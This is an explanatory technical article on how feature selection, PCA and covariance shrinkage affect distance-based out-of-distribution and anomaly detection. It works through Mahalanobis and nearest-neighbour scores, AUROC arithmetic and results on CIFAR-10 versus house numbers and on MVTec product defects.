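# Feature selection and dimensionality reduction for out-of-distribution detection

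## How distance-based detection works, and why the number of dimensions matters

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying inputs to a machine-learning model that come from a different source or class than its training data. Inputs that come from the same source and classes as the training data are in-distribution (ID). An ordinary classifier can't make this distinction because it assigns every input to one of its known classes. A network that sorts photographs into ten classes will put a picture into one of the ten even if it belongs to none of them, often with high confidence. An OOD detector runs alongside the network and scores how unusual each input is. Researchers call OOD inputs "near" when they resemble the ID data and "far" when they do not. For a network trained on dog breeds, an unfamiliar breed is near and a page of handwriting is far. When there is only one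 normal class, such as defect-free products on a production line, the task is usually called anomaly detection.

Many detectors work by distance. The network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its feature vector, and the detector measures how far this vector lies from those of the training data. A vector often has 500 to 1,000 numbers, and only some of them may help distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, so engineers sometimes shorten the vectors before measuring distance. Feature selection keeps only some of the original features. A projection replaces the features with a smaller number of combinations of them. Either step can greatly improve detection or ruin it, and simple arithmetic explains most of the reasons.

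### From a photograph to a verdict

Suppose someone uses a phone app that identifies garden birds to photograph a squirrel. The app's network transforms the photograph layer by layer, and the last layer converts the result into a score for each species. The output of the layer before it is the photograph's feature vector, which has d features, say 512. Before release, the developers passed all n training photographs through the same network and stored their feature vectors, or a summary of them. The detector measures the distance from the squirrel's vector to the stored data. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the app shows "unknown" instead of a species.

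The threshold is set using only bird photographs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) sets it so that a high share of ID inputs, typically 95%, passes. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) expresses the same rule with an error rate α. It sorts the distances of the n reference vectors and uses the one at position n(1 − α) as the threshold. A major practical advantage is that building the detector requires no photographs of squirrels. However, the procedure doesn't show which of the 512 numbers will differ between a squirrel and a bird.

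Two metrics summarise a detector's performance. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random OOD input scores as more unusual than a random ID input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

### Two ways of measuring distance

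Ordinary Euclidean distance treats a gap of 10 units the same in every direction, which makes little sense if one feature normally varies by 10 units and another by 1. The Mahalanobis distance measures gaps in units of the ID data's own spread. With mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ (the d × d table of the features' variances and covariances), its square is

D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1, a vector 10 units from the mean along the first has D² = 1, while one 10 units from the mean along the second has D² = 100.

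A classifier's training data usually form several clusters, one per class, and a single mean sits somewhere between them. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, therefore gave each class j its own mean μⱼ and scored an input by its distance to the closest one:

D²(x) = the smallest value, over all classes j, of (x − μⱼ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μⱼ).

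All classes share the matrix Σ, which Lee and colleagues computed from the pooled deviations of the training vectors from their own class means. This class-conditional version of the distance became standard. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) revived the single-mean version as the "marginal Mahalanobis distance" and found it competitive in most settings, even though it ignores the classes.

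The nearest-neighbour (KNN) detector computes the Euclidean distance from the test vector to each of the n training vectors and takes the K-th smallest as its score. It needs no means or covariance. Sun and colleagues first scaled every vector to length 1, and used K = 50 for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They argued for KNN partly because the Mahalanobis distance assumes Gaussian (bell-shaped) clusters, and their network's features failed a statistical test of this assumption in every class.

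With the same network, KNN had an average FPR95 of 29% over five OOD collections, compared with 38% for the Mahalanobis distance. But the Mahalanobis distance did better on photographs of house numbers, where it let through 9% of OOD inputs against 28% for KNN. On pictures of places, it let through 84% against 48%. A detector's performance can depend heavily on the kind of OOD input, and a good part of this has to do with how each distance weighs the directions of the feature space.

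### Principal directions

Principal component analysis (PCA) rotates the axes of the feature space so that the features become uncorrelated, then sorts the new axes from those along which the ID data vary most (the leading directions) to those along which they vary least (the trailing directions). To reduce the number of dimensions, PCA keeps the first m directions and drops the rest.

In these coordinates the Mahalanobis distance takes a very simple form. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d be the variances along the principal directions, and let yᵢ be the coordinate of x − μ along direction i. Then

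D²(x) = y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + … + y_d²/λ_d.

Each term is a squared coordinate divided by that coordinate's variance in the training data, so every direction contributes 1 on average for ID data, however large or small its variance. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) stresses that a small departure in a low-variance direction can therefore produce a very large term. Dropping directions removes their terms from the sum, and Kamoi and Kobayashi call the result a partial Mahalanobis distance.

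KNN adds up squared differences without rescaling them, so the directions with the most variance dominate the distance. If the few hundred lowest-variance directions together hold 1% of the variance, they add little to the distances between typical inputs, and removing them barely changes how KNN ranks those inputs.

Rotating or rescaling the features does nothing for the Mahalanobis distance unless some dimensions go. Replace every vector x by Ax, where A is any invertible matrix. The mean becomes Aμ and the covariance AΣAᵀ, and the squared distance becomes

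(x − μ)ᵀ Aᵀ (AΣAᵀ)⁻¹ A (x − μ).

Since (AΣAᵀ)⁻¹ equals (Aᵀ)⁻¹ Σ⁻¹ A⁻¹, A and Aᵀ cancel with their inverses, leaving the original formula. A PCA that keeps all d components therefore does not change any Mahalanobis score.

Rotating the features also leaves KNN scores unchanged, because rotation preserves all lengths and angles, but rescaling can change them. Whitening, for example, divides each principal coordinate by its standard deviation. *ReMaD* (2026) uses the fact that Euclidean distance after whitening is the Mahalanobis distance, so KNN on whitened features is a different detector from KNN on raw ones. PCA software also subtracts the mean before rotating, which changes the angles between vectors. If the features are scaled to length 1 after this subtraction, the KNN scores change even when all components are kept. Apart from such side effects, PCA can help or harm detection only through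 the dimensions it drops.

### The central trade-off

We can estimate how much an uninformative dimension weakens detection by assuming that the ID features are Gaussian and that the detector uses their true mean and covariance. D² for ID data is then the sum of d independent squared standard normal variables. This sum follows the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, which has average d and variance 2d (Guillot, Godichon-Baggioni and colleagues, 2026, *Streaming robust covariance estimation and sequential outlier detection*). If the OOD data differ from the ID data only in their mean, which lies at squared Mahalanobis distance s from the ID mean, their D² has average d + s and variance 2d + 4s.

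AUROC is the chance that an OOD draw exceeds an ID draw. The difference between the two draws has average s and variance 4d + 4s, and for all but very small d it is roughly normal. Hence

AUROC ≈ Φ( s / √(4d + 4s) ),

where Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal. The shift s stands in the numerator. The number of dimensions appears only below the line, because every dimension without a shift adds random variation to both scores and nothing to the gap between them.

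| Dimensions in the distance | Squared shift s they contain | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.62 |
| 10 kept out of 1,000 | 10 (half) | 0.87 |
| 10 kept out of 1,000 | 0.2 (one hundredth) | 0.51 |
| 10 kept out of 1,000 | 0 | 0.50 |

Keeping only 10 of 1,000 dimensions raises AUROC from 0.62 to 0.87 if those 10 hold half of the shift, but lowers it to 0.5 if they hold none. When s is small compared with the number of dimensions d, the argument of Φ is close to s/(2√d), so keeping m dimensions that hold a fraction f of the shift improves AUROC if f exceeds √(m/d). For 10 out of 1,000, this threshold is about a tenth. Dimensions chosen at random hold on average only m/d of the shift (a hundredth here), which is always below the threshold. Reduction therefore needs some knowledge, or luck, about where the OOD data will differ. If the shift is spread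 evenly over all dimensions, dropping any of them lowers AUROC.

Contrary to the formula's assumptions, real features are not Gaussian, and OOD data differ from ID data in more than their mean. In a direction where OOD vectors vary less than ID vectors, the term yᵢ²/λᵢ averages below 1 and makes the OOD input look more normal. Enough such directions can push AUROC below 0.5, a value the formula cannot produce. The formula helps explain what affects AUROC, but it should not be used to predict the AUROC of a particular network.

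The effect does, however, appear in simulations and real networks. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) constructs a case in which ID and OOD data have different means in the first dimension and identical means in all others. Summing over the uninformative dimensions obscures the difference in the first. The paper's remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to a single background Gaussian without removing any dimensions. In a simulation in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021), the false positive rate rises as the number of dimensions grows from 100 to 1,000 while the distance between ID and OOD data stays fixed.

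The clearest evidence from real networks comes from *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025). Li and colleagues ran PCA on ID and OOD features from four image classifiers trained on ImageNet-1k, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever gave the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. The average gain over using all features was more than 10 percentage points. This is an upper bound on what selection can do, not a method for practical use, because they used the OOD data both to run the PCA and to choose the number of components. The selection also failed to transfer in one of the networks, where the 32 components that helped most against one OOD collection lowered AUROC on two others, one of textures and one of plants and animals. Li and colleagues conclude that no detector can fully identify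 the irrelevant features without knowing the OOD data.

That may be too pessimistic for a given network, which could place unfamiliar inputs in a consistent location. But the location varies between networks. Janiak and colleagues recomputed FPR95 with only the first few or only the last few principal directions. Some networks came close to their best result with a small number of leading directions, while others needed most of the directions. One, a vision transformer pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k, did best with mainly the trailing directions.

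### Distance concentration and its limits

People often confuse the argument above with an older one for why many dimensions are bad. In *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?*, Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999) studied the distances from a query point to n data points as the number of dimensions grows. They proved that if the variance of these distances, divided by the square of their mean, tends to zero, then the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest tends to 1. Independent, identically distributed dimensions satisfy this condition, and so do many kinds of correlated ones. In their simulations, the distinction between nearest and farthest began to blur at 10 to 15 dimensions. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) restates the result for the vectors that current systems use to search text.

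The Gaussian case above shows the same concentration. D² has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √(2d), so its relative spread is √(2/d), or 45% at d = 10, 14% at d = 100 and 4.5% at d = 1,000. This concentration alone does not harm detection. If every dimension contributes a squared shift of 0.1, so that s = 0.1d, the formula gives an AUROC of 0.56 at d = 10, 0.68 at d = 100 and 0.93 at d = 1,000. Detection improves because the gap between ID and OOD distances grows faster than the spread around it.

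Beyer and colleagues listed exceptions to their result. The important one here is data in tight clusters with a query that falls inside one of them, which is roughly what a well-trained classifier produces for ID inputs. Durrant and Kabán later proved the converse theorem in *When Is 'Nearest Neighbor' Meaningful*, that distances keep their contrast whenever the relative variance does not vanish. They applied it to a model in which a few hidden factors, plus independent noise, generate all the features. In that model, distances do not concentrate as long as the number of features that carry some of the factors grows in proportion to the total number of features. Dependence between dimensions also slows concentration, according to *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012). *The Curse Revisited* (2021) gives examples where the contrast goes to zero but the nearest neighbour of a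 noisy point is still, with high probability, the right one.

For KNN detection, *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) derives a lower bound on the gap between ID and OOD scores that weakens as the dimension grows, and uses it to argue for measuring distances in a subspace of the features. A weaker bound does not necessarily mean that the detector performs worse. In *A survey on unsupervised outlier detection in high-dimensional numerical data*, Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012) object to grouping separate difficulties under the term "curse of dimensionality", including concentration and irrelevant attributes that conceal the relevant ones. The irrelevant attributes are the main concern for detection.

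### Estimating the covariance from a finite sample

So far the detector has used the true covariance. In practice it has to estimate the covariance from data, and the matrix for 512 features has 131,328 distinct entries. In *Spectrally Robust Covariance Shrinkage for Hotelling's T^2 in High Dimensions*, Robinson and Latimer (2025) study this same problem of testing one new point against a reference sample. They note that we can't expect to estimate all the entries roughly correctly unless the sample size n is much larger than the number of features d.

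The error has a definite direction. Keep the mean known, for simplicity, and estimate Σ from n Gaussian training vectors. The average squared distance of the training vectors themselves is then exactly d. The average for fresh ID vectors is larger, namely

d · n / (n − d − 1).

The covariance estimate fits chance variation in the training sample, so it understates the variance in some directions. Dividing by a variance that is too small inflates the distance of any vector not used in the estimate. With d = 16 the effect is small: fresh ID vectors average 17.2 for n = 242 and 16.6 for n = 500. With d = 272 and n = 500 they average 599, more than twice the training average of 272. No training vector can score above n, here 500, so a threshold set on the training data would reject most fresh ID inputs, and developers have to use held-out ID data instead. Estimating the mean as well makes little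 difference, since the distribution that Guillot and colleagues give for that case has a mean of about 602.

A held-back sample corrects the threshold but does not change the ranking of inputs. The estimated variances are wrong by different factors in different directions, which adds noise to every score. When d and n are both large and d is below n, random matrix theory shows that this error multiplies the argument of Φ in the AUROC formula by about √(1 − d/n). With s = 20 and n = 500, this lowers AUROC from 0.72 to 0.65 at d = 272 but leaves it at 0.95 at d = 16. Extra dimensions therefore lower AUROC both through d itself and through d/n.

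When d exceeds n, as with d = 272 and n = 242, the formula for the average has no meaning any more. The n training vectors span at most n dimensions, the estimated variance in all remaining directions is exactly zero, and the matrix has no inverse. *DOD* (2025), a paper on outliers in data of this shape, describes the result as a collapse of the classical distances. Software often falls back on the pseudoinverse, which inverts the non-zero variances and ignores the other directions. Two odd things follow. Every training vector now receives the same squared distance, n if the mean is known, so the training scores carry no information at all. And an OOD input that departs from the training data only in the ignored directions looks perfectly normal. (Residual scores, which measure the part of a vector that a projection leaves out, go after precisely such departures.)

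Pooling the classes can make the covariance estimate more reliable, because a shared matrix is estimated from all the samples, while a separate matrix for each class uses only that class's samples. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) gives this as a practical reason for sharing the covariance, whether or not the classes have the same shape.

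Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, separated the effect of the covariance estimate from that of the network. They studied how chatbots can detect requests they were not built to handle. They trained the language model RoBERTa, with d = 768, on only five examples per type of request, then computed the covariance from either 60 vectors or about 30,000. With the same limited training in both cases, AUROC was 0.85 with 60 vectors and 0.99 with about 30,000, so the features were good enough and the poor estimate of Σ had lowered the score. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 vectors. A covariance matrix computed from fewer than 768 vectors has no inverse, so this result suggests that detection can still work without one if the sample covers the directions that matter.

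### Shrinkage as an alternative to dropping dimensions

Nobody has 30,000 extra examples in the situation Talur and colleagues had in mind. What they proposed was shrinkage, which blends the estimated covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix:

Σ(shrunk) = (1 − α) Σ(estimated) + α · v · I,

where v is the average of the estimated variances and α lies between 0 and 1. The principal directions stay the same. Each variance λᵢ moves towards the average and becomes (1 − α)λᵢ + αv, which is never zero, so the inverse always exists.

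Talur and colleagues fixed α at 0.1. With five examples per class, shrinkage raised AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94 on the dataset of the previous experiment, and from 0.71 to 0.95 on a version of it with only three classes. On a dataset with 150 classes, where five examples per class already give 750 vectors, the gain was half a percentage point, and it vanished with ten examples per class. Setting all the covariances to zero and keeping only the variances of the single features did nearly as well as shrinkage in most of these tests. The Ledoit–Wolf estimator chooses α automatically by minimising the expected squared error between the shrunk and the true covariance, and it performed almost identically to the fixed α in the same tests. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) applies this estimator to the features of an object detector because their covariance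 is poorly conditioned, meaning that its largest and smallest variances differ greatly.

Robinson and Latimer describe both shrinkage and dropping dimensions as ways to weight each principal direction according to its estimated variance λᵢ. The plain Mahalanobis distance uses the weight 1/λᵢ. PCA before the Mahalanobis distance uses 1/λᵢ for the first m directions and 0 for the rest. Shrinkage uses 1/((1 − α)λᵢ + αv), which hardly changes the weights of the leading directions but reduces those of the trailing ones. With v = 1 and α = 0.1, the weight of a trailing direction with a variance of 0.01 falls from 100 to about 9.

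Shrinkage therefore reduces the weight of the trailing directions, whereas PCA removes them, so shrinkage keeps some of any signal that lies there. But it suppresses useful terms if the OOD data differ mainly in trailing directions whose variances the sample has estimated well. The Ledoit–Wolf α doesn't prevent this, because it is chosen to estimate the covariance matrix accurately, which may not give the best detection. Robinson and Latimer derive a more flexible, nonlinear weighting designed for detection power, and report up to 50% more power than leading competitors at a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. Unlike the plain distance, the distance with shrinkage also changes when the features are rescaled, because "a multiple of the identity" depends on their units, though rotations still leave it unchanged.

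### How large a difference in AUROC means something

A measured AUROC is an estimate from a finite number of test inputs. For a detector with no skill at all, tested on a OOD inputs and b ID inputs, its standard error is

√( (a + b + 1) / (12ab) ).

With 20 inputs of each kind, this error is 0.09, so a detector no better than chance will score above 0.59 or below 0.41 about a third of the time. With 100 of each it is 0.04, and with 1,000 of each 0.013. The smaller group limits the precision, so with 20 OOD inputs the error is still 0.065 even with 10,000 ID inputs. The error is usually smaller for detectors well above chance. When two detectors are tested on the same inputs, the choice of inputs tends to raise or lower both scores together, so the difference between them varies less than either score. The formula covers only variation from the choice of test inputs. When Talur and colleagues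 repeated their five-example experiment 20 times with new training samples, the AUROC of the unshrunk Mahalanobis distance varied with a standard deviation of 0.05 on one dataset and 0.09 on two others.

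## CIFAR-10 photographs against house numbers: the signal in low-variance directions

The detector of Lee and colleagues assumes that all classes have the same covariance, meaning that their clusters have the same shape and orientation. Kamoi and Kobayashi thought this implausible for a neural network and asked why the detector works anyway. They concluded that it relies mostly on directions in which the training data hardly vary and which the classifier hardly uses.

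Their main experiment uses CIFAR-10 as the ID data and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, as the OOD data. The network is a ResNet (a common type of image classifier) trained on CIFAR-10, with 512 features in its final layer before the class scores. Lee and colleagues had measured an AUROC of 0.939 for the Mahalanobis detector on this pair, compared with 0.899 for a baseline that uses the classifier's highest class probability as the score. The Mahalanobis detector was still far from reliable, with an FPR95 of 45%.

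### Why the shared covariance is implausible

The case for a shared covariance rests on an equivalence. Suppose each class j is Gaussian with mean μⱼ and the common covariance Σ, and makes up a share βⱼ of the data. The log-probability that an input with features x belongs to class j is then, apart from a term that is the same for every class,

μⱼᵀ Σ⁻¹ x − ½ μⱼᵀ Σ⁻¹ μⱼ + log βⱼ.

This is linear in x, and so are the class scores from a network's last layer. Lee and colleagues inferred that a trained network's features might follow such Gaussians. To support this, they assigned each test image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance, which was about as accurate as the network's own classification.

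But the equivalence holds only for comparisons between classes. The squared distance also contains the term xᵀΣ⁻¹x, which is the same for every class and so cancels in classification. A detector compares different inputs, so the term does not cancel. Good classification accuracy is therefore no evidence that the Gaussian model describes the features well.

Kamoi and Kobayashi also had reason to doubt the model's assumption that all classes share one covariance. The last layer multiplies the feature vector by one weight vector per class, so the decision depends largely on the feature vector's angle. Each class therefore tends to spread out along its own ray from the origin, and clusters stretched in different directions can't have the same covariance. A network with only two final features, trained on handwritten digits, shows this clearly. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) later reported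 that the feature vectors of more recent image classifiers have lengths that don't fit the Gaussian model, and that this related mismatch harms detection.

Since the model fits so badly in two dimensions, Kamoi and Kobayashi suspected that the detector benefits from the many directions that the classifier doesn't need, which only high-dimensional feature spaces have.

### Nine components for classification, 503 for detection

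They first tested classification by running PCA on the 512 features and training a linear classifier on different subsets of the components. The classifier reached 94.1% accuracy both with all 512 components and with only the first 9. With components 10 to 512 it reached 20.5%, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes.

For detection, they computed partial Mahalanobis distances, which use only some of the principal directions, for both the class-conditional detector and their marginal variant. The marginal variant computes its mean and covariance from all features together, regardless of class.

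| Distance | Components | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Class-conditional Mahalanobis | 1–512 | 0.9392 |
| Class-conditional Mahalanobis | 10–512 | 0.9405 |
| Class-conditional Mahalanobis | 1–9 | 0.8809 |
| Marginal Mahalanobis | 1–512 | 0.9392 |
| Marginal Mahalanobis | 10–512 | 0.9394 |
| Euclidean, from the mean | all features | 0.8933 |

Components 10 to 512 detect house numbers as well as the full set does, although they are nearly useless for telling the ten classes apart. The first nine alone do slightly worse than the Euclidean distance, which also fits the hypothesis. According to Kamoi and Kobayashi, these nine hold about 70% of the variance, or nearly 8% each, while the other 503 average 0.06% each. The Euclidean distance therefore depends mostly on the first nine, whereas the Mahalanobis distance gives the average later component about 130 times the weight of the average component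 among the first nine.

The table is weaker evidence against the leading directions than it may seem. On average, the nine leading directions contribute only 9 of the 512 units in an ID input's squared distance, so dropping them could hardly have changed the score unless house numbers differed very strongly along them. The gain of 0.0013 from dropping them, in one trained network, is too small to mean anything.

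The trailing directions do better as a group because there are so many of them, although each carries less signal on average than a leading direction. Solving the AUROC formula from the previous section for the squared shift s gives about 10 for the nine leading directions and about 75 for the 503 trailing ones, or 1.2 per leading direction and 0.15 per trailing direction. The formula fits this experiment only loosely (it predicts an AUROC of 0.96 for all 512 directions together, and the measured value is 0.94), but the difference per direction is large.

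### Why nine is a natural place to cut

There is a good reason to use nine components when a dataset has ten classes, although Kamoi and Kobayashi call their choice of nine arbitrary. Subtracting the overall mean from each class mean gives ten vectors. If the classes are equally large, as in CIFAR-10, these vectors add up to zero, so each one can be computed from the other nine, and together they span at most nine dimensions.

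The covariance of all features is the sum of the between-class covariance (the spread of the class means) and the within-class covariance (the spread of the inputs around their own class mean). The between-class covariance is zero outside the nine dimensions spanned by the differences between the ten class means. If the classes are compact and far apart, it also dominates the total, so the first nine principal components will be close to the directions that separate the classes.

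Long training pushes networks towards this arrangement. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained image classifiers well past the point of near-zero training error. The within-class variation shrank towards zero, and the class means moved towards a simplex, where they are all equally far from the centre and from each other. They called this neural collapse and observed it on seven datasets, including CIFAR-10. In a fully collapsed network with ten classes, exactly nine principal components would have nonzero variance.

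The classification test leaves the class means in the data, so its components match those of the marginal distance, whose AUROC for components 10 to 512 is 0.9394. The class-conditional rows of the table use components computed after subtracting the class means, which removes the between-class variance. The first nine of these components may therefore not be the directions that separate the classes, though the two sets may overlap considerably if each class does stretch along its own ray.

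Neural collapse also suggests why unfamiliar inputs might show up outside the nine class directions. *NECO* (2023) reports that the average OOD feature vector becomes nearly orthogonal to the class means. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes the detector built on this observation as measuring the share of a feature vector's length that lies in the leading ID directions and treating a small share as a sign of OOD data. The orthogonality is an empirical regularity that *NECO* assumes in its proof.

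If it holds for centred features, the two Mahalanobis distances should behave very differently on the first nine components. An OOD input would land near the middle of the simplex, close to the overall mean but far from every class mean, so the class-conditional distance would flag it. Its marginal distance would be close to 0, compared with 9 for every ID input in a fully collapsed network, so it would look more normal than the CIFAR-10 images. A marginal score for components 1 to 9 would have tested this, but Kamoi and Kobayashi did not include one in their comparison.

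### What the marginal distance shows about class information

The marginal distance matches the class-conditional one to four decimals, but most of this agreement follows from algebra. The match is therefore not strong evidence that class information is irrelevant to detection.

Rescaling the feature space so that the within-class variance is 1 in every direction leaves all Mahalanobis distances unchanged. The ten class means still span only nine dimensions around the overall mean. In the other 503 of the 512 directions, every class mean coincides with the overall mean, so the between-class covariance adds nothing to the variance. The two distances therefore have identical terms in those 503 directions, whatever the network and the OOD data, and can differ only in the remaining nine.

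So the experiment shows that nine of the 512 terms made no difference for house numbers, not that class information is irrelevant. The marginal detector still depends on class labels indirectly, since the network learned its features from them.

Combining detectors gives better evidence for the hypothesis. ODIN, an older method, scores an input by the classifier's highest class probability after two adjustments that sharpen the contrast between ID and OOD inputs. If the Mahalanobis distance used the same information, adding ODIN to it should help little. Kamoi and Kobayashi tuned both on house numbers and tested them on LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, with a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. ODIN alone had an AUROC of 0.811, the marginal distance 0.881 and the combination 0.969. Most of their other pairs also improved, but with a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, adding ODIN lowered the AUROC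 on LSUN from 0.767 to 0.564.

### Other kinds of novelty and other networks

The partial distances for OOD detection were computed for one ID dataset, one OOD dataset and one cut. House numbers look very different from photographs of animals and vehicles, and a new kind of animal might differ from CIFAR-10 in other directions. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, the leading directions are the informative ones for a pair of similar datasets.

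A single cut after component 9 also can't show whether the signal is spread evenly across the remaining 503 components or concentrated just after the cut. This matters for methods that discard only the lowest-variance directions. *ReMaD* removes these as noise but can keep enough of the others to retain 99% of the variance, which would preserve many of the directions that worked here. Negated PCA, a method for product defects, instead drops the leading directions.

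In *WDiscOOD*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) split the features by their usefulness for classification rather than by variance. They rescaled the features by the within-class covariance, found the directions that best separate the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and gave each input two scores. The first was its distance to the closest class mean in those directions, and the second was its distance to the overall mean in the remaining directions, which carry little class information. With a ResNet that has 2,048 features, the second score alone reached an average AUROC of 0.866, nearly as high as the 0.872 for both scores combined. It had a lower FPR95 than the first score on three of the six OOD datasets, including one of textures. The first score had the lower FPR95 on the other three, two of scenes and one of plants and animals.

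Low-variance directions also carry signal in other experiments. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021) applied the same decomposition to language models and found that the vectors of OOD requests vary more in the last components than in the first. In *MaRS* (2026), which works with residual vectors, the ratio of OOD deviation to ID variance is 1.64 times larger in the low-variance directions. But a large deviation doesn't always mean good detection. Janiak and colleagues compared two versions of the same vision transformer and found that the one with stronger average separation in many directions had an FPR95 no better than the other's, and sometimes worse.

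Kamoi and Kobayashi compared the marginal distance with the class-conditional one on 18 combinations of network, ID dataset and OOD dataset, but they did not split the spectrum. Their detectors combined scores from all layers of the network, with weights fitted to known OOD examples. When those examples came from the dataset used for testing, results for the two distances never differed by more than 0.8 percentage points.

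When the tuning examples came from a different dataset than the test examples, either distance could score much higher than the other. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tuned on house numbers, the marginal distance had an AUROC of 0.767 on LSUN and the class-conditional distance had 0.434. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tuned on LSUN, the marginal distance had 0.788 on house numbers and the class-conditional distance had 0.979. It's hard to tell how much of these gaps is due to class information and how much to layer weights that did not transfer.

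They also used the partial distance to detect adversarial examples, images altered slightly to make a classifier fail. Dropping the first nine components usually changed little. For CIFAR-100 this is a poor test of the hypothesis, because 100 classes can occupy 99 dimensions and dropping nine leaves most of them in. Class information also mattered more for adversarial examples. Against one attack on a ResNet, the class-conditional distance scored 0.853 and the marginal distance 0.735.

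The clearest counterexample in the paper comes from networks trained by metric learning, which learn to place examples of the same class close together instead of learning a fixed set of class scores. The ID and OOD data were two different collections of handwritten characters, Omniglot (which covers many alphabets) and EMNIST respectively. With an ordinary classifier, the marginal Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.81 and the Euclidean distance 0.47. With two metric-learning networks, the Euclidean distance did better than the marginal Mahalanobis distance, at 0.85 against 0.80 in one and 0.72 against 0.57 in the other. Kamoi and Kobayashi concluded that low-variance directions may be useful specifically in ordinary classifiers, and advised caution with other architectures and datasets.

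## Product defects: keeping only the directions in which normal images barely vary

Kamoi and Kobayashi tested only one cutoff in the list of principal components, on one pair of datasets. In *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020) tested several cutoffs on 15 datasets of manufactured products. They also concluded that the most useful directions for detection are those in which normal images barely vary.

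Their data came from MVTec AD, a standard benchmark for finding product defects. It covers ten kinds of object, such as bottles, screws and toothbrushes, and five textures: carpet, grid, leather, tile and wood. According to *Multi-AD* (2026), its defects fall into 73 types, including scratches, cracks, stains and missing parts. *MambaADv2* (2026) reports 3,629 training images, all of defect-free items, and 1,725 test images. Each category is a separate anomaly detection problem, so a detector fitted on defect-free bottles must detect defective bottles. These anomalies are near-OOD because a scratched bottle, for example, still looks much like a defect-free one.

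The individual training sets are small, ranging from 60 images of toothbrushes to 391 of hazelnuts, with an average of 242 (*Mahalanobis PatchCore*, 2026).

### One Gaussian per layer

Rippel and colleagues used EfficientNet-B4, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, without further training on the products. They took its output at nine successive levels of the network and averaged each output over the positions in the image to get one feature vector per level. For each level, they fitted a single Gaussian to the normal training images and used the Mahalanobis distance from it as the anomaly score. They also tested the plain sum of the nine distances, which avoids choosing a level.

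Level 7, the best single level, has 272 features. Only three of the 15 categories have more than 272 training images, so in the other twelve the ordinary covariance estimate has no inverse. Rippel and colleagues therefore used Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage throughout.

At level 7, the Euclidean distance from the mean had an average AUROC of 0.829. Dividing each feature by its own standard deviation raised this to 0.851, and the full Mahalanobis distance reached 0.967. Most of the improvement thus came from the correlations between features. Two features may each vary widely across sound bottles but rise and fall together, in which case their difference hardly varies at all. A defect that breaks this link shows up in the difference, though neither feature looks unusual alone. Selecting individual features can't isolate such a direction, whereas PCA can. (In the chatbot experiments of Talur and colleagues,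 ignoring the correlations did little harm, so their importance depends on the data.)

### Cutting by share of variance

Rippel and colleagues set their cutoffs by share of variance rather than by a fixed number of components. "PCA 99%" keeps the leading components that together hold 99% of the variance in the normal images, and "NPCA 1%" (negated PCA) keeps the trailing components that together hold 1%. They then fitted the Gaussian to the components they kept. The table gives the average AUROC over all categories, with its standard error in brackets.

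| Components kept | Level 7 | Sum of nine levels |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.967 (0.010) | 0.948 (0.016) |
| PCA 99% | 0.934 (0.021) | 0.896 (0.034) |
| PCA 95% | 0.871 (0.040) | 0.822 (0.060) |
| NPCA 1% | 0.961 (0.010) | 0.956 (0.013) |
| NPCA 0.1% | 0.945 (0.013) | 0.955 (0.012) |
| NPCA 0.01% | 0.896 (0.025) | 0.940 (0.016) |

Discarding the last 1% of the variance lowered AUROC at all nine levels, and discarding the last 5% lowered it further at every level. Knowing that 99% of the variance was kept does not tell us how much of the signal remains. Tembine (2026) proves in *The Risk Shadow of Principal Component Analysis* that PCA can even retain more than 99.9999% of the variance and lose all information about rare failures.

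PCA 99% and NPCA 1% split the components at the same point, but PCA 99% keeps the leading ones and NPCA 1% keeps the trailing ones. Comparing them is therefore the most direct test of which components are more useful for detecting defects. The trailing components scored 2.7 percentage points higher at level 7 and 6 points higher in the sum. The leading components still reached 0.934 at level 7, so they also contain plenty of useful information. Rippel and colleagues call the trailing components "crucial", which is fair for the summed score but rather strong for level 7.

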